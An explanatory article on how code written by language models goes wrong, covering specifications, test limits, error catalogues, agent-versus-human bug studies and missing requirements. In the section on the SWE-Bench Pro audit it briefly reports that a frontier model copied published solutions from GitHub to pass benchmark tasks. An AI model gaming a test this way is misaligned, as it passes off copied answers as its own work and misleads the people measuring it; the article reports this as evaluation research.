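# Errors and missed requirements in code written by language models, and whether structured workflows reduce them

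## What does it mean for generated code to be wrong?

A language model is a program trained to continue text. People now use these models to write software by describing in ordinary language what a program should do. The models have quickly become much better at this. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks drawn from the history of real projects. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best models went from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months.

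Generated code still goes wrong. A common proposal is to put the model inside a structured workflow, with a written statement of what the software must do and fixed stages with checks between them. Whether that helps depends a good deal on what "wrong" means, because a computer reports some errors within a second, while others can go unnoticed in working software for years.

### How a model writes and runs code

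*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, responds to a request. The software first translates the request and its own instructions into tokens, which are integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a word or part of a word. The model then produces new tokens one at a time, each depending on the text so far, and the software translates them back into text. The choice of each token is usually partly random, so the same request can lead to different programs on different runs.

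Nothing in this procedure compares the program with what the person intended. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes generated code as "plausible by construction" but not "correct by construction". It looks right, compiles, and often passes a few tests.

A coding agent can also try out the code. The model can only emit text, but that text can include a request to use a tool, such as one that lists the files in a folder or runs a program. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Some people call the harness the scaffold, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes the confusion the two words cause. The loop continues, sometimes for hundreds of tool calls, until the model writes a message to the user instead of another request.

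If a program crashes, the loop adds the error message to the prompt, and the model can write a repair. If an error produces no message, the agent has nothing to react to. The agent's closing message is also weak evidence that the task succeeded, because it is generated text like the rest. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

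In a workflow, developers set the order of steps in advance and the model does the work within each one, whereas an agent chooses its own next step. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) makes roughly this distinction. It also describes the gate, a check on an intermediate result before the next step begins. A workflow for a billing feature might have the model list the billing rules, stop at a gate if the list omits the method of payment, and otherwise write the code. A workflow can also use an agent for one of its steps.

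### One refund, four grades of failure

Suppose a company sells a subscription for 30 euros a month and asks a model for a function that refunds the unused days when a customer cancels. A customer cancels after day 10. In June, which has 30 days, 20 days are left, and the refund is 30 × 20/30 = 20.00 euros. In July 21 of 31 days are left, so the refund should be 30 × 21/31 = 20.32. The model returns this:

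```python
def refund(price, cancelled_on):
    unused = 30 - cancelled_on.day
    return round(price * unused / 30, 2)
```

The function takes the monthly price and the cancellation date, and it treats every month as if it had 30 days. It returns 20.00 in both June and July. In any 31-day month, it underpays by *d*/31 of a euro for a cancellation after day *d*, so the July refund is 32 cents too low. For a cancellation after day 31, it returns −1.00, which charges one euro to a customer who should get nothing back.

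The most basic failure is code that does not build or run. Another version of the function might look up the length of the month by calling `calendar.days_in_month`. The name sounds plausible, but Python's calendar module has no such function (the real one is `monthrange`), so the program stops with an error when it reaches that line. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) mentions calls to non-existent functions and libraries as a known fault of generated code. This fault is the easiest to catch, provided somebody runs the line. In many languages the compiler, which translates source code for the machine, rejects such a call before the program runs. Python raises the error only when it executes the call, so a bad call in a rarely used part of the program can go unnoticed.

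The next kind of wrong code runs but fails a test. A test is a short piece of code that runs the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For 10 July, the expected result is 20.32, but the 30-day version returns 20.00, so the test would fail. The developer or agent then knows that something is wrong and has an input that reproduces the failure.

Another version might compute 20.32 correctly but send the money to the customer's card, when the company wanted to give account credit toward a later month. The tests all pass because they check only the amount. This is a requirement mismatch, because the code runs but doesn't do what the company wanted. No error message appears, but there is a fair chance someone will notice the mismatch, since somebody in accounts will see money leaving.

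A silent bug gives no signal. The 30-day version is a silent bug if the only test is for June, because it passes that test. Each customer who cancels on 10 July then gets 32 cents too little, and few people recompute a refund that looks about right. Councilman and colleagues found a similar bug in generated code for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The task was to set an environment variable, a named setting that programs read, by replacing its line in a file. Some of the generated programs searched for a line beginning with the variable's name but left out the equals sign after it. A search for `key` then also matches `keys`, and the program can overwrite a setting that wasn't part of the request.

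The grade of a failure therefore depends on the checks as well as on the code. A test for July would catch the bug in the same three lines of Python, but the bug stays silent if the team checks only June. The boundaries between grades are also not sharp, since the card refund failure is silent only until someone opens the accounts.

### Correct according to what?

In July, 20.00 is wrong only if the company counts real days. If its terms of service treat every month as 30 days long, 20.00 is right and 20.32 is wrong. Code is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, a written statement of what the software must do that is separate from the code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes a definition by Turner on which a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact", which means that if a program and its specification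 disagree, the program has to change.

The encyclopedia entry adds a layer above the specification: the intention of the people who want the software, which the specification can misstate. In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, where a machine fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, where it carries them out but still does not accomplish its task. If the written specification mentioned only refunding unused days, the card refund is an error of conclusion, because the program meets the specification but the company is unhappy with it.

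Councilman and colleagues define this mathematically. Let *T* be the set of all programs in some language and *U* the subset that the user would accept. *U* usually contains many programs, since there are many ways to do the same job. A program *p* is correct if and only if *p* ∈ *U*. No computer can check this directly, because only the user knows what belongs in *U*. A computer can at best check whether *p* belongs to ⟦*s*⟧, the set of programs that satisfy a formal specification *s*. If *s* captures a good description of what the user wants, ⟦*s*⟧ contains all of *U* and generally other programs too, because descriptions leave things out. Their example is a request to create a file at a certain path, which doesn't specify the file's contents, owner or access permissions. The card refund is likewise in ⟦*s*⟧ but not in *U*.

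Many requests fit more than one specification. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reading keeps a single 2 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while another drops every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. A typical model response implements the first reading, and whether that is a mistake depends on what the user meant. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". This gap predates language models by decades. Anthropic's guide to evaluations notes that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret unusual cases differently.

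### What a test suite can tell

A specification can cover every input, but a test covers only one. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) calculated how long it would take to test every input to a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. That leaves only "testing by sampling", which can miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra therefore concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never "show their absence".

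The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains that the remark has an exception, since a tester can try every possible input when a function has finitely many. If the price is fixed at 30 euros and the code uses only the day and the length of the month, the refund function has 118 possible inputs, because months have 28, 29, 30 or 31 days and 28 + 29 + 30 + 31 = 118. The 30-day version is right on 30 of them, including any single test in June. A developer could write all 118 tests, but each needs an expected answer, which has to come from a specification. Even then, the tests would miss the problem with the card, because they check only the amount.

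This method can't be applied to larger programs, which are also more likely to contain errors. Dijkstra reasoned that if each of *N* components is correct with probability *p*, the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly *p*ᴺ. For a hundred components that are each 99% likely to be correct, that is about 37%.

Sampling also limits the figures quoted for how well models program, since most come from hidden tests, which the model cannot see while it works. In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, each task starts from a reported problem in an open-source Python project, and the model gets only the report and the code as it stood before the repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that graders then run two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group already passed on the old code and checks that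 the edit hasn't broken anything else. The edit resolves the task only if both groups pass. The pass rate, or resolve rate, is the share of tasks whose solutions pass the tests.

Because runs differ, the same agent can look excellent or unreliable depending on how many attempts a company counts and whether one or all of them must succeed. Pass@1 is the pass rate with one attempt per task, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In Anthropic's example, an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts. It has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding all three times.

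A pass rate measures agreement with the hidden tests, which are another approximation of what somebody wanted. Some tests are too strict and reject programs that belong in *U*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The problem report never mentions that name, so a correct repair that uses a different one fails. Other tests are too lax. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined test-passing repairs that behaved differently from the developers' own and found that 28.6% of them were certainly incorrect.

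SWE-Bench Pro has both problems, and OpenAI now estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. If about 70% are sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% pass rate must come from broken tasks.

Maintainers of real projects judge code by a stricter standard than whether it passes the tests. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so this is not a count of bugs. METR notes that the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback, and does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

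## What kinds of errors do language models make in code?

Pass rates measure how often generated code fails, but not how it fails. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong in everyday work. The researchers searched GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, for commits (saved changes to a project) whose messages blamed an AI tool for a fault, using phrases such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". They read the 914 results and confirmed 230. They also read 299 ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared publicly, and confirmed 453 exchanges about a mistake in the code. Finally, they interviewed 20 people who program with AI tools. They sorted the issues from all three sources into 87 types.

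Functional errors are the largest group, at 38.8% of the confirmed instances. In these cases the code is valid, but it does the wrong thing, does only part of the job or fails on some inputs. About a quarter of the instances stop a program from building or from finding the parts it needs, such as broken syntax, a wrong file path or a call to a function that doesn't exist. Another 11.8% make the code hard to read or change, but not necessarily wrong. Duplicated code is a typical example. Problems in this group came up in 95% of the interviews. The rest concern configuration, user interfaces, performance, tests and documentation.

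### What the commonest errors look like

The two most common types of error were choosing an unsuitable algorithm (71 instances) and using a function or attribute that does not exist (69 instances).

One developer wanted a program that restored stress marks, the symbols that show which syllable to stress. The generated code treated the mark as punctuation and split words wherever one appeared, so later steps could not put the mark back. Over the conversation, ChatGPT patched the spacing, punctuation and word matching but did not fix the splitting. Similarly, in a program for reading receipts, ChatGPT kept extending one search pattern to fit each new receipt format until the extensions caused crashes. Of the 71 instances of this type, 54 come from conversations and only 7 from commits. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers rarely commit code whose logic is visibly wrong, so counting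 only from project histories would make the error look rare.

Calls to non-existent functions are easier to detect but not always easy to repair. In one conversation, the code called `getElement` on a type of object that has no such function. The developer reported the error, and ChatGPT proposed several repairs that led to more unresolved names. After a few rounds it returned to a version with the original fault.

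A call to a real function can also be wrong, if the function doesn't suit the task (36 instances) or receives the wrong values (32). In a project named TypeAgent, Copilot wrote a call to `selectRelevantChunks()` where the program needed `selectChunks()`. The developer first thought the problem was with data types and only later saw that the name was wrong. Another program had an error that a compiler would not flag. It was supposed to detect the Caps Lock key but checked for key number 20, which is the letter T in the library it used.

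Missing corner cases account for 44 instances. A corner case is an unusual input that the code has to treat differently, such as an empty list. One program assumed that every batch of data would contain a list of items, and it crashed on the first batch that didn't. The fix in commits is often a single added check.

A less common type of error, with 15 instances, is the invented value. One script downloaded OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and compared the file's checksum, a string of characters computed from its contents, with a stored one. Copilot updated the OpenSSL version from 3.5.1 to 3.5.2 and replaced the stored checksum, but the new checksum did not match the new file, so the script would have downloaded the right version and then rejected it. The correct checksum could not be inferred from the surrounding code, so someone had to look it up or compute it.

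In about 50 instances part of the requested functionality was missing, often because the model had lost track of it over a long conversation.

These percentages are shares of complaints. They do not show how likely generated code is to contain a given error, because nobody counted the code that worked. They also leave out errors that developers did not notice. The refund function that underpays by 32 cents in July would be counted only if somebody found the mistake, fixed it and blamed the AI tool in writing. The commits end in October 2025 and the conversations are with ChatGPT only, so the newest models are absent. The sorting is also approximate, since two readers of the same commit chose the same top-level group in only 65% of cases before they discussed their disagreements.

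### Exercises, real projects and agents

Most earlier research gave models set tasks and studied the failures. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) examined 333 failing programs by three early models, CodeGen, PanGu-Coder and Codex. The models had to write Python functions from real open-source projects, given only the first line of each function and a short description. The researchers left out functions that depend on other code in the same project, since even a human programmer might be unable to write those from the description.

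The errors fell into ten patterns. Misinterpretation of the request was the most common at 20.8%, followed by missing corner cases at 15.3%. The next three, at 9.6% each, were references to undefined objects, unfinished code, and "silly mistakes" such as a condition whose two branches do the same thing. Syntax errors made up 6.1%. Some misinterpretations stemmed from the task description. For one task, the description did not match what the tests checked and every failure was a misinterpretation, although each model produced at least one correct solution.

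The mix of errors also varied by model. Missing corner cases made up 23.5% of errors for Codex, the strongest of the three models, but only 5.6% for CodeGen. Syntax errors were less common for Codex (3.3%) than for CodeGen (9.1%). This looks like a shift from obvious errors to subtle ones as models improve, but undefined objects don't fit the pattern, because they made up more of Codex's errors (10.5%) than CodeGen's (5.1%).

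In *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2024) compared the errors models make in exercises with those they make in tasks from real projects. They sorted 5,072 bugs from seven models into syntax errors, runtime errors (the program starts but crashes or takes too long) and functional errors (it finishes with the wrong result). They then wrote 140 further tasks based on functions from GitHub projects started in 2024, to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks with each outcome for the two best models. HumanEval+ consists of short interview-style exercises and APPS+ of longer problems, many from programming competitions.

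| Tasks | Model | Solved | Syntax error | Runtime error | Functional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | GPT-4 | 85.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 13.4 |
| HumanEval+ | Claude 3 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 19.5 |
| APPS+ | GPT-4 | 51.5 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 39.3 |
| APPS+ | Claude 3 | 43.2 | 2.7 | 7.7 | 45.7 |
| Real projects | GPT-4 | 44.3 | 5.7 | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| Real projects | Claude 3 | 45.7 | 1.4 | 22.1 | 30.7 |

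Functional errors are the largest class everywhere, but runtime errors make up a much larger share of failures in real projects. For Claude 3, they account for about 14% of failures on APPS+ and 41% on the real-project tasks. Dou and colleagues trace much of this difference to the data that real functions handle, such as arrays with several dimensions, where the generated code was often written for a different shape from the one it received. However, a program that crashes counts only as a runtime error, even if its logic is also wrong.

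This matters for coding agents, which can run their code and read the error messages. In the same study, GPT-4 was given 120 of its own failing programs, along with the error messages and a list of bug types, and asked to repair them. After one round, 29 of the programs worked. All the syntax errors were gone. Of the runtime errors, 23% were fixed and another 46% had become functional errors, because the program now ran to the end but returned the wrong result. Agents repeat this process many more times, so their finished code should crash rarely, and a larger share of the remaining errors should be functional.

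There is little direct evidence on this question. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) examined 1,210 agent-written repairs that Python projects had accepted. The study used SonarQube, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns without running it, to compare each project before and after the change. Most of the new issues were code smells, which are signs of poor structure rather than faults. Bugs were less common but often severe. SonarQube doesn't check code against its intended purpose, so it would miss most misread requests and unsuitable algorithms.

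The wider literature also lags behind current tools. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 studies, starting from a search in April 2025. Of these, 61% included Python and 44% relied on existing public datasets such as HumanEval. The survey describes syntax errors as the most frequent type, which is hard to reconcile with the table above. Coding exercises also leave out whole types of error. When Tufano and colleagues compared their catalogue with five earlier ones, 50 of the 87 types were new, including the invented value, which interview exercises are unlikely to reveal because they seldom require data such as a checksum.

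### Which errors come from predicting text?

Many people call language models' errors hallucinations, but researchers disagree about what the word covers. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to broken syntax, crashes, wrong results and poor quality, including security flaws, which is nearly everything that can go wrong with code. Dou and colleagues reserve it for code that runs but has little to do with the request. Tambon and colleagues call an object hallucinated if the program uses it but it was never defined. Asking how each error arises is more informative.

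Invented names and values follow most directly from how models write, which is one token at a time, with no step that checks whether a name refers to anything. `getElement` looks like thousands of real function names. A false checksum also looks right, but only one string is correct, and the model can't work it out from the surrounding text. Tambon and colleagues noticed that undefined functions are usually named with words from the request. When asked to turn file paths into search patterns, Codex wrote one line that passed each path to `find_path_to_glob`, a function that didn't exist and would have had to do the whole conversion.

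Other errors seem to come from copying something nearby or familiar. One description included an example of a polygon with four corners, and Codex wrote a function that works only for four-cornered polygons. A model writing in CUDA, a language for graphics processors, used `__global` instead of `__global__`. The Caps Lock error may come from mixing up two libraries that number keys differently.

Models also add steps that nobody requested. When Codex was supposed to list a program's options in a line of text, it sorted them alphabetically first, which made the result wrong. A developer on a much later project complained that Copilot "was sorting poll options alphabetically for no reason". Sorting before output is common in published code, so the models may have added it because it was a likely continuation.

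Respondents to a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Tambon and colleagues found that missing corner cases and misread requests most resembled human mistakes and were among the hardest errors to diagnose. One respondent said they would also have forgotten the newer form of internet address that a generated function had missed. In interviews by Tufano and colleagues, eight of the 20 people thought that many AI faults resemble human ones, but almost everyone had also met bugs that seemed specific to AI. Three compared the faults to those of junior developers.

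The distinction between the two kinds is not entirely clear. People mistype function names too, but their editor marks the error at once, so it rarely remains in finished code. An agent that runs its code gets a similar warning. The claim that people seldom make these mistakes is also based on the judgement of researchers and survey respondents, because Tambon and colleagues did not collect human attempts at the same tasks.

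Some errors start with the request given to the model. Tufano and colleagues could identify a cause for 186 issues. They attributed 116 to the model, for example because it had invented a function or ignored an instruction. The other 70 began with the request, which was incomplete in 43 cases, ambiguous in 24 and wrong in 3.

### Do agents introduce more bugs than people?

Several studies from 2026 compare pull requests by agents and people on the same projects. A pull request is a proposed change that becomes part of the project once someone merges it. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, matched by project and period. They traced the lines repaired in later bug fixes back to the commits that introduced them.

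They divided each project's time with agents into four stages. In all four, a slightly smaller share of agent pull requests contained a bug-inducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last stage (*p* = 0.021), where it was very small.

However, the tracing method is unreliable. In an earlier test on bugs with known origins, its precision was 0.39, so about six in ten of the commits it identified had not introduced the bug. Its recall was 0.67, so it missed a third of the commits that had. If such errors affect both groups equally, they make any real difference between the groups harder to detect. The similar results for agents and people are therefore weak evidence that both are equally likely to introduce bugs.

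A more careful count found that agents' pull requests needed repair more often than humans' did. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that repaired an earlier one within 30 days. Two people judged a sample of the possible repairs, and a language model judged the rest. When the researchers rechecked some of the model's decisions, they agreed with 90% of the repairs it had identified. Of 2,012 agent pull requests, 3.68% needed a repair, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans' (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The relative difference is considerable, but the absolute difference is little more than one additional repair per hundred merged pull requests.

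Simple rules such as "a later fix touched the same file" flagged 22.9% of the full set of agent pull requests, but checking each case confirmed a repair for only 4.5% of the full set. This gap is one reason to give less weight to counts from companies that sell code review, such as CodeRabbit. Their tools count flagged problems rather than confirmed bugs, and the companies benefit from high counts.

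Very large samples don't solve the problem either. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, looked at each bug fix and identified the previous commit to the same file. Agents had written that earlier commit less often than their share of all commits would predict. But the calculation covers only bug fixes by people, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the agent that wrote the faulty change also submitted 69.6% of the repairs. The calculation therefore probably leaves out most repairs of agent code, which would make that code look better than it is.

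None of these projects assigned tasks at random. If developers give agents the simpler jobs, a similar bug rate would hide a weakness, but they may instead give agents the harder ones. Most of the data come from 2025, so they describe older agents.

Differences between products may be larger than the difference between agents and people. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often a commit that undid earlier work touched the main file of a pull request within 90 days of its merge. The rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex agent (a later product than the early model of the same name) and 14.5% for Devin, an agent from the company Cognition. Three other agents were close to the human rate. The order of Codex and Devin was reversed when Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted confirmed repairs instead of undone changes. Codex had the highest repair rate of the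 five agents, at 5.5%, while Devin's was 3.7%.

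## Why does generated code miss what was asked for?

Requests for software often leave out details. A model can still write the code because there is always some likely way to continue the text, so it fills the gaps with choices that nobody deliberately made.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, distinguish omissions from ambiguity. A request to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database omits the number of seconds that counts as quick. A request to select "countries in the Middle East" gives a criterion, but it is ambiguous because people disagree about which countries belong. Some requests contradict themselves, such as one that asks for statistics on schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

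In these cases the person could settle the matter if the model asked, but sometimes the person hasn't thought of the requirement. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the response got lost. If an agent builds the module as asked, some customers will pay twice. The owner didn't mention charging each order only once because the problem hadn't occurred to them.

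A developer writing for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes a milder case. The developer wanted an app to show when to leave home for the bus, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built one in about two minutes. But the model picked the wrong stop, so the app correctly predicted the wait for buses going the other way. The developer, who promotes a tool that derives requirements, blames the lack of a written requirement. The article doesn't quote the original request, so the error could equally be a plain mistake by the model.

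A model can also drop a requirement that the person stated clearly, which tends to happen over long conversations.

### What the SWE-Bench Pro audit found

Benchmark tasks also omit information, and repairing them gives a rough test of how much the omissions matter. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. They repaired 391 and removed 89, a total of 480 (66%), which left 642 tasks. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

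| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | 1 | 33 |
| Grading setup or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

In 141 tasks, the tests required something that the instruction didn't mention. One task asked for a program to list the applications installed on a Mac. When the program could not read an application's name, the hidden test required it to use the folder name without the ending, so `Sample.app` became `Sample`. The instruction didn't mention removing the ending, and every agent failed. Once the instruction included this requirement, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

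Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the review. Each instruction had to state any behaviour that the original developers' solution added and a hidden test checked, but not how to program it. The engineers never altered a test to match an instruction. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote the code from the revised text alone. They kept the revision only if that code passed the hidden tests.

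On the repaired set, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 99.1%, Kimi K3 97.5% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. The weakest of the 11 systems, Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2%. Scores vary much more on the 51 hardest tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%.

Removing bad tasks can't account for the whole rise in scores, so the rise alone doesn't show that poor instructions had been holding the models back. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2% on the original tasks, so it failed about 152 of them. Even if all 89 removed tasks were among those failures, it must have failed at least 63 of the tasks that remain, and it now fails only 4.

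But the grading changed as well. Under the old version, the grader could not apply its own tests if the agent had edited the same test data file, and this alone cost Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, 44 runs. Another change should have lowered the scores. Dan and colleagues cut off the agents' access to the internet after one frontier model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, only 237 of those solutions held up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions. The old scores were thus too low in one respect and possibly too high in another, and the difference between 79.2% and 99.4% doesn't measure the effect of clearer instructions. (The harness may also have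 differed, though switching it moved two of the three models that Dan and colleagues tried by less than two points.)

Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no system had solved under the old instructions. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. The earlier runs included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so weak programming ability probably doesn't explain most of those failures.

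That doesn't mean that missing information caused 141 failures. The engineers added 94 of the 119 missing statements in a final pass over the whole set, not in response to a confirmed complaint, and agents may have guessed many of these details correctly before the additions. Most of the additions are small, such as an exact value or the order of a list. A real user might not mind `Sample.app`, which a hidden test rejects.

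### What happens when researchers withhold requirements

A cleaner test keeps the task, the model and the grading fixed and changes only what the model knows. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, and a second language model plays the client, who knows the full requirements. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the finished software passed every test.

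| Model | No contact with client | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

These differences are far too large to be noise, and no change in grading can explain them. A task has about five requirements, and the software must meet all of them to pass. Without any contact, GPT-5.6 Luna still met 37.5% of the individual requirements by guessing and using the supplied files. At that rate, it would seldom meet all five. Some of the missing details are also nearly impossible to guess, such as the exact output format the tests require.

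About a quarter of the tasks fail even with complete requirements, so missing information is not the only cause of failure. The comparison covers only the two cheapest of the study's nine models. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions. Li and colleagues did not run it with the complete requirements, so it is unclear how many of its 33 failures they would have prevented.

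Liu and colleagues found a similar drop in tasks where the agent could, in principle, have worked out the missing requirements on its own. They wrote 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, and hid clues to every unstated requirement in the project's code, records or behaviour. Eight frontier models completed between 61% and 83% of the tasks when the instruction listed all the requirements. When it listed only some, they completed between 3% and 28% at the first attempt, and each model's completion rate fell by at least 53 percentage points.

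### Do agents notice the gap and ask?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten 500 problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, removing much of the detail. The early agents it tested almost never asked the simulated user a question unless the prompt told them to, even when the report was severely incomplete.

The researchers then mixed complete and shortened reports and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. When the prompt only allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the shortened reports. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, that fell to 18%, and the model rarely asked about complete reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question under any prompt, and Llama 3.1, under the stronger prompts, asked about more than 90% of the reports that needed no clarification.

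Answers to the models' questions helped. In a separate experiment, the prompt required models to ask questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports. Older and weaker models reached lower percentages, down to 54% for Llama.

Trinh and colleagues tested models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Annotators removed or obscured several pieces of information in each task, and the agents could ask about them at any time. On software tasks, the agents resolved only 24% to 36% of these gaps. They solved 1% to 9% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 67% to 85% when they had all the information.

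The design makes that drop as steep as possible, because the researchers kept only tasks that reference models almost always failed without asking. In ordinary work, a model that guesses is sometimes right. The low rate of useful questions is a separate finding. On the software tasks, only 26% of the questions from Claude Opus 4.6 concerned an actual gap. Asking more questions would not necessarily be better, because an agent that asks fifty questions to fill four gaps takes more of a person's time than it saves.

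The agents in the Upwork tasks were explicitly told to clarify the important details before they started, and they could ask as many questions as they wanted, but they stopped asking early. By the end of a typical conversation, the simulated client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. The client answered what the agent asked but did not volunteer the rest. A real client might volunteer more, but is also less patient and doesn't always know the answer.

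### How requirements get lost along the way

Tufano and colleagues describe a conversation in which a developer asked ChatGPT to add a `Yield` method to an F# program that would set all values to reasonable defaults. ChatGPT did so correctly. The developer then asked it to extend the program to more types of data. The new version handled them but left out the `Yield` methods, and the developer pointed out the omission.

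In a chat like this one, the model may rewrite the whole program with each change, and an earlier feature survives only if the model reproduces it. Nothing checks the new version against the old requests. An agent that edits a few lines of a file leaves the rest unchanged, so it should be less likely to delete a feature by accident. Half of the people whom Tufano and colleagues interviewed had encountered missing or incomplete features, but accidental deletion accounts for only five of the instances in the catalogue. Neither figure measures how often models lose requirements as a conversation grows.

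In the Upwork experiment, Li and colleagues compared agents that asked all their questions before coding with agents that could alternate between asking and coding. The alternating agents did much worse, even though they could ask about problems as they arose. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 49% to 26%, and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Both models also answered a separate set of questions about the requirements less accurately.

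Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers as code, guesses and the client's replies accumulated in the same conversation. This is plausible but unproven. The agents may instead have questioned the client less thoroughly once they had started to build.

Asking first can miss gaps that only become visible once the work begins. In the database tasks of Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and only 11% when it had only the request. This is compatible with the benefit of asking early if the agent reads the project, then asks, and only then writes code. The agents in the Upwork tasks could inspect the files before they asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also found that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked about four questions per task, whereas Qwen 3 Coder asked six and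 learned little more. Still, in the real conversations behind the Upwork tasks, clients revealed 69% of the later requirements in the first quarter of the exchange and the rest after that.

A model can also describe a requirement correctly and then write code that doesn't meet it. In one Upwork task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should raise an error if the historical data was malformed, but return an empty result if the data was valid and empty. Its code began by converting whatever it received into a list. This turned an invalid empty input into a valid empty list, so the program never raised the error. Across the nine models, between 6% and 8% of all requirements were ones that the model described correctly but its software failed to meet when tested.

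### What a usable request contains

If missing information matters this much, better requests should lead to better results. Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes*, looked for this effect in 265 pull requests whose developers had linked to a ChatGPT conversation. They scored each prompt from 0 to 2 for context (such as existing code or an error message), specificity (a clear goal with limits) and verification (a way to check the answer).

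Specific prompts were far more likely to produce code, but this result is of limited interest because the conversations without code include general questions, such as how programmers usually name a certain kind of function. Among the 141 conversations that produced code, specificity made no clear difference to whether the developer used it, but each additional point for verification was associated with about eight times the odds of adoption (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.4). If the chance of adoption were 50% at one verification score, it would be about 89% at a score one point higher.

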